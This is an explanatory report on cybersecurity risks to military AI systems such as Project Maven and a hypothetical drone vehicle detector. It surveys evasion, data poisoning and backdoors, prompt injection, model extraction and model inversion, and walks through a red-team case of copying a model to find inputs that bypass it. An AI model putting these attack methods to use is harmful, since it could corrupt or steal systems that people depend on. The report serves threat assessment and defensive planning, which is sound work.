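# Cyberattacks on military AI, and how shared data catalogues and open-source tools change the exposure

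## Military AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

Military AI systems contain at least one trained model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in drone video, combine intelligence for a commander, and draft or summarise documents. These systems run on ordinary computers and networks, so an enemy can break in and steal, alter or block what is on them. The model adds further vulnerabilities, because an attacker outside the network may still mislead it with a doctored image or plant false examples in the data it learns from.

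Armed forces are also changing how they build these systems. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) lists data in shared catalogues, has many teams build on common platforms, and takes tools and even finished models from public sources. Each of these practices removes some vulnerabilities and introduces others.

### Training a model and using it

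Suppose an army wants a model that recognises vehicles in pictures from a reconnaissance drone. We will call this hypothetical model the example detector. Its developers start with, say, 100,000 photographs, and people label each one as a truck, a tank or an empty road. The model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are random at the start, so the model's first answers are worthless.

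The training program puts a photograph through the formula, compares the answer with the label and calculates a penalty, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the detector gives "truck" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a truck, the loss is 0.51. At 0.8 it would be 0.22. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It goes through all the photographs this way many times.

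Programmers don't write a rule for what a truck looks like into an image-recognition model, and nobody can simply read one off the weights after training. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, 2025), calls scanning bare weights meaningless, because nobody can tell from the numbers alone what a model can do. A reviewer who reads ordinary code line by line has some hope of finding a planted fault, but much less hope of finding one in a model's weights.

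After training, the developers test the detector on photographs they held back, then put it to use. From then on the weights normally stay fixed, and the detector returns a label and a probability for each new picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage.

Training takes labelled data, training code and a great deal of computing power, usually on graphics processors. Many teams start from weights someone else trained. Deployment takes the finished weights, a smaller program to run them, a live sensor feed and a computer near the sensor, which for the detector is a small one aboard the drone. To make the model fit, engineers often store each weight in less memory. Storing the detector's 25 million weights at 8 bits each instead of 32 shrinks it from 100 megabytes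 to 25. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, count even this conversion as an opening for attackers, because researchers have shown that compression can trigger a fault hidden in the model.

The location of the computers also matters. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department is asking Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

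### What armed forces do with them

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects and people in footage from aircraft, drones and satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has explained the programme by saying that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

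Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of that work. It gathers drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps into one display. In Stanley's public demonstration, a user clicked on an object to turn it into a detection, which then entered a workflow. The software proposed courses of action and helped find the best asset for striking the target. The user then chose a course of action and passed it on for execution, all without leaving the system.

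Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, according to Harper. Officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of that campaign, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Marines now file their situation reports through it. All these figures come from officials who run or promote the programme, and they measure volume and do not show how often Maven was right.

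Maven's spread also gives attackers more passwords to try to steal, because it puts more accounts on more networks. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps licence covered only certain commands, which could reach Maven only over SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified as secret. The new licence covers every command, over any network on which a user has authorised access. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that they suspected a system put together in such a rush had many security flaws, but did not name any.

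The third use is staff work with large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and can summarise, translate, answer questions and write code. Staff can use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal. Some other systems also contain language models. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven, a system for choosing targets, had integrated Anthropic's language model, Claude. Part of Maven had therefore been trained by an outside firm, on data the Pentagon did not collect. A language model that can search files, send messages or run programs by itself is called an agent.

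### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers describe damage by the property that an attacker has broken.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can learn a piece of information. An enemy who copies the detector's training photographs breaches confidentiality and finds out which of its own vehicles the drones have photographed and from what distance.

Integrity means that data, code and results are what they should be and that nobody has altered them without permission. If someone tampers with the detector so that it labels a missile launcher as a civilian lorry, the map in the command post shows no threat on that road.

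Availability means that a system responds to authorized users in time. If an attacker overloads the servers behind Maven during an assault, situation reports stop arriving at headquarters.

Staff at a command post notice a dead screen within minutes, but they may act on a wrong label for weeks because it looks like any other label on a working screen. For a system that helps to choose targets, a breach of integrity can therefore be the hardest kind of breach to detect and the most harmful if missed.

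### The families of attack

The usual vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from a NIST taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025. It divides attacks into four families: evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance for anyone who designs, deploys or governs AI, and is not specific to armed forces.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial input. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on the signs. A similar attack on the detector would alter a tank's appearance so that the model misses it but a human still recognizes it.

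Poisoning attacks happen while the model is being trained. The attacker either places false or altered items in the training data (data poisoning) or changes the model's weights directly (model poisoning). Both methods can leave a backdoor, a fault that shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a vehicle detector might pass every test and fail only on vehicles with a certain mark on the roof. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor poisoning requires control over both the training data and the later inputs, because the trigger has to be added to those inputs.

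Privacy attacks extract secret information from a trained model by querying it. An attacker may work out whether a particular photograph was in the training set, reconstruct some of the training data, or copy the model's workings. Older security writing classes these as attacks on confidentiality, but machine learning researchers tend to say "privacy" even when the secret is the model's weights rather than personal information.

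Misuse concerns generative models, which produce text or images. The attacker bypasses the owner's limits on the model, for instance to obtain instructions that it should refuse to give. One common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text or files and a language model follows them as if they came from its user. Injected instructions can also make a model leak documents (confidentiality) or falsify a summary (integrity), so a defender who classes prompt injection only as misuse will miss most of the harm it can do.

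The four names also don't cover energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker sends a model queries that require unusual amounts of computing, until it becomes too slow to be useful. These attacks target availability, and the attacker needs only permission to query the model.

Military AI systems also face conventional cyberattacks, meaning intrusion, theft, sabotage or denial of service that would work on any computer system, with or without AI. Vassilev and colleagues leave these attacks to older taxonomies, but they say that many AI systems are vulnerable to them, so defenders must account for them as well.

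| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What it mainly damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Influence over what reaches the sensor or the input | Integrity |
| Poisoning | In training | Control over some data, labels, weights or training code | Integrity or availability |
| Privacy attack | In use | The ability to send queries and read the answers | Confidentiality |
| Misuse | In use | A way to send the model text or files | The owner's limits on use |
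| Conventional cyberattack | At any time | A way into the computers or accounts, or a way to overload them | Any of the three properties |

Smith and Ingram argue that, given access to the network, a cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in academic papers. An intruder who can write to the drone's ground station can simply replace the model's weights file instead of calculating a pattern of stickers to fool it. They add that such an intruder may have new aims, such as slowing the model down or overwhelming its operators with false alarms.

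There is some evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples about which the detector was unsure, the study found 100 adversarial inputs, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than use the optimisation methods in the research literature. But criminals who can try a thousand fake pages a day have little reason to work on one perfect attack, while a state at war may have good reason to do so. Smith and Ingram's argument also depends heavily on the condition "given access". Getting access to a classified network takes most of the effort in attacking it, but anyone on the ground can throw a patterned sheet over a truck without that access.

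### Catalogues, repositories, platforms and open components

Shared data catalogues, central repositories and common platforms are different services, though people often use the names interchangeably. A shared data catalogue is a searchable list of an organisation's data sets that describes what each holds, where it is and how to get access. The data may stay with their owners. A 2026 Pentagon order requires the department's components to keep such catalogues. A central repository is a single store that holds data copied from many systems. Advana, the Pentagon's analytics system, has worked largely in this way. A common platform provides shared computing, tools and security services that many teams use to build or run their AI systems, as the Pentagon intended with its Joint Common Foundation.

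The damage from a breach depends on which system the attacker enters. Suppose that three brigades hold drone footage for training the detector. An attacker who breaks into the catalogue learns that the footage exists and which brigades to target for it. Breaking into the repository lets the attacker steal the footage of all three brigades at once. An attacker who takes over the platform may be able to alter the detector and every other model that teams build there.

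Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. Maven brings many feeds into one place and lets commands build their own workflows. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The military therefore has fewer systems to defend, but many more people depend on Maven.

Teams also reuse components from outside. An open-source tool is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Examples include PyTorch and TensorFlow, the frameworks developers use to build and train many models. An open-weight model is a trained model whose weights anyone may download. Its training data and training code may stay secret, so it can be less open than open-source software. Much of this reuse is necessary because few organisations own all the data that a large model requires, as Vassilev notes,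 and few can develop such a model themselves.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out of it or change it. If the detector's developers start from an open-weight model, an enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an adversarial input made for one model often works on another. But if the developers train a model from scratch on a small budget, they might end up with a weaker model on a poorly maintained server. Whether sharing or reusing a component adds openings for an attacker or removes them depends largely on who can reach the component and what the developers would have used instead.

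## Listing what can be attacked and by whom

The example detector's developers need a list of its components to judge who can reach each one. They found their 100,000 labelled photographs through a shared data catalogue and copied them from the three brigades that hold them. They downloaded an open-weight model that an outside group had trained on everyday pictures, then used a common platform to train it further on the drone photographs. In flight, the drone sends the detector's labels and probabilities to a ground station.

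### Drawing the boundary

A system boundary separates what the developers must defend from what belongs to somebody else. The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, July 2025) discusses this boundary and divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer consists of the computers, storage and network that host the model, and it supplies computing power and security monitoring. The model is the algorithm and the data set it learned from.

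The platform and the model need different checks. A scan of the platform's servers can find an outdated program with a known flaw, but it won't find a backdoor in the detector's weights. According to DoD, scanners made for AI models don't yet replace ordinary ones. The model can rely on some of the platform's protections (control inheritance), but the developers still have to work out which ones.

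The detector is trained on the platform and runs on the drone, so it has two infrastructure layers. The boundary has to include both, along with whatever moves between them.

Data feeds and suppliers are easier to forget. DoD tells teams to assess every connection that crosses the boundary, including the data streams the system depends on, and to sign an agreement with the owner of each outside system about what the two will exchange. The people who guard the network also need the agreement to know that an AI system has permission to copy thousands of files at night, because this looks a lot like theft. Suppliers must meet the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system.

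Suppose the developers include the platform and the drone in their security assessment but leave out the brigades' file servers. Someone with an account at one brigade relabels 500 missile launchers in its photographs as lorries, and the detector trained on these images learns to ignore launchers. The platform still passes every scan, since nobody has broken into it. When the errors are discovered, the developers search the platform for an intruder, although the labels were changed at the brigade. The brigade had kept the photographs for its own reports and assumed that anyone who reused them would check the labels.

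The downloaded model poses the same problem. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, warns that most organisations will acquire large language models with little or no way to determine the risks of running them. It singles out models from China, whose training data nobody outside can trace. It recommends examining a system under four headings (environment, platform, model and data) and addressing each risk under at least one. This gives data its own heading, whereas the Pentagon's guide counts the data set as part of the model, where a busy team could overlook it.

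Training can also change how secret a model is. Kressel and colleagues explain that a model whose weights stay fixed retains nothing from the secret material it processes. If the weights change after exposure, the developers must assume that the model now contains the secrets and that a skilled questioner may extract them. The detector's weights therefore need at least as much protection as the photographs.

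The attack surface also depends on when the detector stops learning. If it kept learning from each flight, anyone who could put something in front of its camera could also influence its training.

### Weighing the openings

The developers can't tell from a list of openings which to close first, or whether a change has made the system safer. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) compared versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) called a plain count "naive" because it treats all openings as equal, and proposed a weighted measure. Manadhata and Wing later published that measure in the journal article *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011).

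The measure covers three kinds of opening:

- Entry and exit points are the routines in a program that take data in or send data out. The detector has one that reads each camera frame and another that sends off the labels.
- Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as a network port or the drone's radio link.
- Untrusted data items are stored files that the system reads or writes and an attacker may also be able to reach. The brigades' photographs belong here. An attacker who alters them never has to connect to the platform, which will read the altered files by itself.

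Manadhata and colleagues scored each opening by dividing its damage potential by the effort it takes an attacker to use it. For a routine, they judged damage by the privileges it runs with and effort by the access rights an attacker must first acquire. They then added up the scores separately for each kind of opening.

They tried this on two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Every stored file got a damage score of 1. The effort score was 5 for files that only the chief administrator could reach, 4 for files open to a special account, 3 for files open to any logged-in user and 1 for files open to everyone. ProFTPD had 12 openings at effort 5, 18 at effort 4 and 12 at effort 1:

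12/5 + 18/4 + 12/1 = 18.9

Wu-FTPD had 23 at effort 5, 12 at effort 3 and 9 at effort 1:

23/5 + 12/3 + 9/1 = 17.6

Wu-FTPD had more openings of this kind, 44 against 42, but the smaller attack surface, because more of them were hard to reach. For entry and exit points, Manadhata and colleagues give nearly equal counts, 107 for ProFTPD and 109 for Wu-FTPD, but totals of 312.99 and 392.33. (The rows of their own table add up to 119 points for Wu-FTPD and a total of 322 for ProFTPD, so these figures are approximate, but the order stays the same.)

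The same thing can happen to the detector. Suppose its developers shut ten web pages that show results to logged-in staff, each with a damage score of 1 and an effort score of 5. To save time, they also open one remote account for replacing the weights file, with a weak password. The account scores 5 for damage and 1 for effort. The number of openings falls from ten to one, but the weighted total (damage divided by effort) rises from 2 to 5. The scores are invented, but they show that a defender who reports only a net reduction of nine openings may have widened the attack surface.

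The scores are a matter of judgement, and changing them can reverse the result. When Manadhata and colleagues spaced the privilege scores 2 apart and the access scores 17 apart, Wu-FTPD had the larger total, 444.6 against 349.7. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD had the larger total, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. A sensible team would try several sets of scores and distrust any ranking that changes between them. The scores matter less when the numbers of entry and exit points differ widely. For two mail servers with 239 and 147 such points, almost no choice of scores changed the order.

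The measure also has limits that matter for AI. It compares similar systems and does not show how many flaws either one contains. It leaves out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from signs such as a computer's timing or power use. It also rates damage by a routine's privileges on the computer. The detector's camera routine may have hardly any privileges, yet a bad picture passed through it could cause the detector to miss a column of tanks. The developers would have to score damage by the effect on the mission, which the method allows but its creators did not try.

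### Going through an attack stage by stage

The developers can consult a catalogue of known attacks to find openings they haven't thought of. MITRE publishes one called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), and DoD took many of the threats in its guide from it. Each column of ATLAS covers one tactic, which is the attacker's goal at one stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it. Case studies follow actual attacks and tests from column to column.

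The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security-training firm CyberDefenders. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to the model and preparing the attack on it, are specific to AI.

The developers go through the columns in order, asking what an attacker could do at each stage and whether anyone would notice. For reconnaissance, they check whether a conference paper or job advertisement names their starting model. For initial access, they list everyone with a password to the platform, including contractors. For model access, they ask who can send the detector a picture and read the probabilities it returns. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance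 and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS and ATT&CK together, so that an exercise covers stolen passwords as well as attacks on the model.

The preparation stage is hard to monitor because much of it can happen on the attacker's own computers. CyberDefenders describe a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The model's owners could not see the team searching the copy. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) breaks a Microsoft exercise into phases. In that exercise, the attackers first tested their altered inputs on the live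 service, which gives a defender one more chance to catch them.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. A team with little time might start with the realized techniques. But a state may save its best methods for a war, so an army shouldn't assume that a "feasible" technique is unlikely to be used.

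The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises the catalogue for relying on documented attacks rather than anticipating new ones, for thin coverage of agents and of models that combine text with images, and for prescribing no controls. MITRE has since expanded its coverage of agents and language models. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The contributors they thank are mostly banks, security companies and technology firms, so the additions probably reflect the concerns of companies that use chatbots more than those of military units that use drones.

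*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five attacks that were missing from ATLAS in June 2025. One is property inference, in which an attacker learns something general about the training data. For the detector, that could be the share of photographs taken in snow, which could suggest where the army expects to fight. Another is Rowhammer, in which an attacker reads one part of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the part next to it. The attacker can then change a weight without permission to write to it. MITRE may have added some of the five since. Any gap in ATLAS is likely to reappear in the Pentagon's threat tables, which DoD calls a starting point rather than a complete analysis.

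Developers also cannot use the catalogue to estimate how likely an attack is. *CORTEX* (2025) describes it as a source of threat intelligence, not a scoring system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks in a data set named after ATLAS, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, so most of those 500 must come from somewhere else. Krawczyk and colleagues also warn that many attacks go unreported. Armies have good reasons to keep quiet about their losses, and the victims who do come forward tend to be civilian. MITRE (2023), for example, cites a foreign tax authority that lost more than $77 million when attackers fooled its face-recognition system.

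### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector has its weights. Training adjusts those weights to lower the loss, and the attacker can use the same calculation to alter a picture so that the loss rises. They can do this in private, as often as they like.

An attacker limited to queries can only send pictures to the detector and read its outputs. With enough queries, the attacker can build a copy of the detector, but a defender can count and limit the queries. The detector sends its outputs only to its ground station, so an enemy would need an account there or a captured drone. A captured drone is worse because the enemy may also be able to extract the weights from it.

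An attacker who controls some of the training data needs no contact with the finished model. For the detector, 1% of the photographs is 1,000 images. The attacker has to alter them before training, perhaps months before the detector flies, and may never learn whether the developers used them.

An attacker who controls the physical scene needs no account on the system. The copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, lists physical countermeasures that include printed patterns, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs aimed at the sensor. But distance, angle and weather keep changing, and a soldier who sets up a decoy seldom finds out how the drone classified it.

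Attackers combine these kinds of access. An enemy who has practised on the open-weight model the detector was built from needs only a truck and some paint to fool the detector. Developers who list the camera's exposure as "physical scene only" will underestimate this threat.

Chinese and Russian military writing suggests that both countries might put in the effort these attacks require. Chinese military writers describe future war as "intelligentized", with AI in every military function, and as a contest between whole systems in which blinding or confusing the enemy's sensors and command networks can matter more than destroying its forces one by one. Misleading the enemy's models would fit that approach. Russian theorists have a much older concept called reflexive control, which means feeding opponents information that leads them to choose, by their own reasoning, what Russia wants. An obvious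 use would be feeding such information to software that proposes targets from pictures.

These writings are weak evidence of capability. Both ideas are broad doctrines, and applying them to AI models is partly inference. An officer's article in an open journal may be a bid for funding or a reply to American writing, and it doesn't show that any unit has built or tested such an attack. The detector's developers can reasonably assume a capable state would want to mislead the detector, but they can't tell from these writings which point of attack the state would try first.

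### The detector's openings

| Opening | Where it lies | What the attacker needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry for the photographs | Data supplier | A catalogue account | The enemy learns which brigades hold footage, and of what |
| Photographs and labels on the brigades' servers | Data supplier | Control of some data | The detector learns false labels or a backdoor |
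| Open-weight starting model | Model supplier | To publish or alter it, or just to download it | A hidden backdoor, or practice attacks on the same weights |
| Open-source training tools | Software supplier | A way to change what the developers download | Hostile code runs on the platform |
| Accounts on the common platform | Infrastructure layer, training | A stolen password or an insider | Theft or replacement of data, code and weights |
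| Compression of the weights to 8 bits | Model | A fault planted in the weights beforehand | Compression triggers the fault after testing |
| Transfer of the weights to the drone | Infrastructure layer, use | Access to the ground station | The drone flies with an altered model |
| The camera | Live data feed | Control of the physical scene | The detector misses vehicles or reports false ones |
| Labels and probabilities sent to the ground | Exit point | A way to read the radio link | The enemy sees what the drone has found, and which disguises work |
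| The drone itself | Infrastructure layer, use | Capture | The enemy gets the weights |

Developers who considered only the drone and its ground station would have listed only the last four rows. The camera takes the least effort to attack, but a painted truck fools the detector only where that truck is parked. Breaking into the platform takes much more work, but an intruder who replaces the weights there affects every drone that receives them.

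## Guarding against conventional intrusion and theft

An intruder needs to know very little about machine learning to do harm on the common platform. Suppose they steal a contractor's password with a fake login page. The contractor's account can read the team's shared folders, where someone has left a script containing an administrator's password. That second password gives them access to the photographs, the training code and the weights file of the example detector. Any company might suffer the same break-in, but the consequences differ here because the intruder has reached a model.

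### What a break-in gives the attacker

The intruder could replace the detector's weights with an altered file of the same name and size, and the drone would load it without an error message. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The developers calculate the hash after testing the detector and sign it with a key that they keep off the platform. Software on the drone then rejects any weights that don't match. This catches only changes made after the hash is calculated, so if the intruder altered the weights before the tests, the developers may sign the bad model themselves. Compressing the weights to 8 bits also changes the hash, so the developers have to test and sign the compressed file as well as the original.

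Altering the training data works more slowly, because it has no effect until the developers retrain the model. It is also harder to trace, because the developers produced the faulty weights themselves and every signature matches. If the developers hashed the photographs and labels when they arrived from the brigades, they could at least show that someone changed the files on the platform.

The intruder could instead copy the files. The compressed weights take up only 25 megabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in 20 seconds. The 100,000 photographs, at perhaps 5 megabytes each, total 500 gigabytes and would take more than four and a half days. An alarm for large transfers may catch someone taking the photographs but miss someone taking the weights. The developers therefore need tighter rules for the weights file: only named programs may read it, the platform logs every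 read, and the machine that holds it can't open outside connections.

Stealing a copy of the detector doesn't change how the original behaves. The enemy can use the copy to prepare adversarial inputs offline, and the developers may not suspect anything until a patterned sheet fools the detector surprisingly well. Changing passwords won't help by then. The developers can retrain the detector, but an input that fools the old version may also fool the new one.

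Finally, the intruder could delete the model or lock its owners out, perhaps waiting for an assault to do so. Drones already in the air would keep working because each carries its own copy, but a central system such as Maven would stop for everyone. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said that the military never depends on a single connection and mixes land lines, undersea cables and satellites (IANS, *Pentagon calls cybersecurity, digital networks a war weapon*). That mix helps when an enemy cuts a cable, but if an intruder has wiped the server, the staff need a clean backup of the model and some practice at working without it.

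### Copying a model and recovering its training data

An attacker who can't reach the weights file can try to copy the model through queries, as Microsoft's red team did. In this technique, called model extraction, the attacker records the labels and probabilities the model returns for each picture, then trains a new model on the pictures and those outputs. The copy has different weights but may behave similarly enough to practise attacks on.

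A limit on queries greatly slows an attacker who is collecting a model's answers. Collecting 100,000 answers takes less than three hours at ten pictures a second, but 100 days at 1,000 pictures a day, which gives somebody more chance to notice the account. The developers could also return the label without the probability, so that the attacker learns less from each answer, but an operator may need the probability to decide whether to send a second drone.

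Model inversion aims instead to reconstruct the training data. In one version, the attacker has the weights and starts with a random image. A program then changes the pixels step by step to raise the probability the model assigns to "tank", using the same kind of calculation that produces adversarial inputs. The result is often an unrecognizable smear, so attackers add an image generator trained on public photographs to keep the result looking like a real scene. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) report in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* that, with such a generator, an attacker who sees only the model's outputs can sometimes do better than one who has the weights.

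Shumaker and colleagues, from a US defence contractor and the military academy at West Point, built a testing pipeline to measure how much a model leaks before anyone deploys it. The pipeline attacks the model repeatedly and collects reconstructed pictures for every class. A second model, which can describe images in words, writes a caption for each. The pipeline then calculates four scores, called losses in the sense of lost secrets (they have nothing to do with the loss in training):

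- Quality loss is the share of reconstructed pictures that an independent classifier, trained on other data, puts in the right class.
- Feature loss measures how often the captions alone lead to the right class name.
- Label loss measures how often the image-describing model picks the right class name when it sees the pictures.
- Model stealing loss is the accuracy that an attacker's own model reaches on the original training data, after learning from public data and the reconstructed pictures.

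The overall score is a weighted average, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄, where each r is one of the losses and the weights w add up to 1. Shumaker and colleagues used equal weights and rated a model as low risk if it scored below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65%, and high risk above 65%.

Suppose the detector scores 40%, 70%, 90% and 44%. With equal weights the average is 61%, a medium risk. But the army may care most about hiding which vehicles the detector looks for, since an enemy who finds a class for a supposedly secret launcher learns that somebody has photographed it. If the army gives feature loss and label loss a weight of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, the score rises to 72.4%, which makes the same model high risk. Reports of the rating should therefore include the weights.

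In their first experiment, Shumaker and colleagues compared three common designs of image classifier. VGG16 scored as high risk, MobileNetV2 as medium and ResNet50 as low, so a team can reduce leakage somewhat by choosing a lower-risk design. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 hardly changed the scores. A second experiment used an attack that tries to recover particular training images. Any state has enough computing power to run this attack, since the fastest setting took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and a heavier one took about 37 hours.

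These ratings come from a public collection of photographs in ten broad classes. Shumaker and colleagues also tested the method on military vehicles, but they designed it for broad categories because image-describing models are worse at fine distinctions, such as telling two types of launcher apart. For the benchmark, they gave the image-describing model the true class names to choose from. A real attacker might have to guess them, so the label scores probably overstate the danger.

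### What auditors found in AI projects and weapons

All these attacks are easier when a system's owners neglect ordinary security. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined AI projects in the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, as well as two contractors that worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Strategic Capabilities Office. *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (June 2020) lists security weaknesses at all six.

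| Missing or weak control | Military components (of 4) | Contractors (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong passwords | 2 | 1 |
| Reports of system activity | 2 | 1 |
| Locking of idle sessions | 1 | 2 |
| Scans for known vulnerabilities | None reported | 1 |
| Complete virus scans | None reported | 1 |
| Physical security | 3 | 2 |

The lapses were mundane. A Marine Corps analyst said that his systems faced no threat because they weren't connected to the internet and he trusted his colleagues. The auditors found the master key to his server room on a desk. At one contractor, workstations failed to lock after 15 minutes as the administrator had intended, and the administrator had never checked them. The contractor's virus scanner also skipped subfolders. The contractor corrected both settings after the auditors pointed them out.

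The Army objected that its project held no classified or controlled data yet, and that one project may not represent the whole service. The Navy argued that the rules did not require the physical controls the auditors wanted. DoD OIG answered that both projects expected to take in more sensitive data later.

The Army had a fair objection to the sample. Six organisations can't show how common these weaknesses were across the Pentagon, and the auditors were checking controls, not looking for intruders. The argument that the data were harmless is weaker. An Air Force administrator made it too, saying that data anyone could download needed no protection. That is reasonable for confidentiality but overlooks integrity, because an intruder can still alter public photographs before a model is trained on them. The auditors also wrote mostly about theft and disclosure rather than alteration.

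Three of the audit's 34 recommendations were closed when it was published. In October 2025, a federal listing still showed three others as open: multifactor login and strong passwords, monitoring for unusual activity, and securing data centres, server racks and keys. DoD OIG addressed each to the chief information officers of all four services, and the listing does not show which services still had work to do. A recommendation stays open until the auditors verify the correction, so the weaknesses may have been fixed, but after five years nobody had supplied enough evidence to close these three. A 2025 Army memo on NGC2, a prototype command system, also raised concerns about monitoring.

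The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had described similar problems in weapons. Its October 2018 report covered tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams used fairly simple tools to take control of weapon systems under development, mostly without being noticed. Poor password management and unencrypted communications made this easier. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Programme officials told GAO they thought their systems were secure, and dismissed some results as unrealistic. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the threat would get worse as commanders relied more on largely autonomous weapons controlled over networks.

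GAO's later reviews are more mixed. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 business programmes, which are office systems, not weapons. Two had no cybersecurity strategy, and four had no plan for moving to zero trust by the 2027 deadline. Zero trust is a design that checks every request, even those from inside the network. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) and its July 2026 edition both lead with delays and rising costs. Managers of a late, over-budget programme have a motive to postpone security work, though those headline findings don't show that any did. The tests GAO described in 2018 are now old, so a weapons team can use them as a checklist but not as a measure of how secure current systems are.

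### Old networks and a tenfold rise

According to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), Stanton warned at a conference on 10 September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, and that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten". Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has fixed them.

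Stanton's tenfold figure seems to describe zero-days in general, and he gave no starting number, period or count for the Pentagon's own networks. The figure therefore doesn't show that those networks have ten times as many flaws as before. The maintenance backlog is a separate problem, because it leaves open old flaws that already have fixes.

In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, who runs a company that tracks exploited flaws, puts newly published vulnerabilities at about 200 a day, or some 73,000 a year. His figure is easier to interpret than Stanton's but can't confirm it, because it covers public flaws. With so many to fix, defenders choose what to repair first, and Dewhurst considers it practically impossible to patch even all the serious ones.

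Stanton also said that attackers with AI can chain together flaws that look insignificant one by one, which makes it harder to choose what to repair. On the detector's platform, one minor flaw might reveal account names, a second might allow unlimited password guesses, and a third might let any logged-in user write to the folder that holds the model's weights. A team that repairs only flaws rated critical would leave all three, and together they would let an outsider replace the model.

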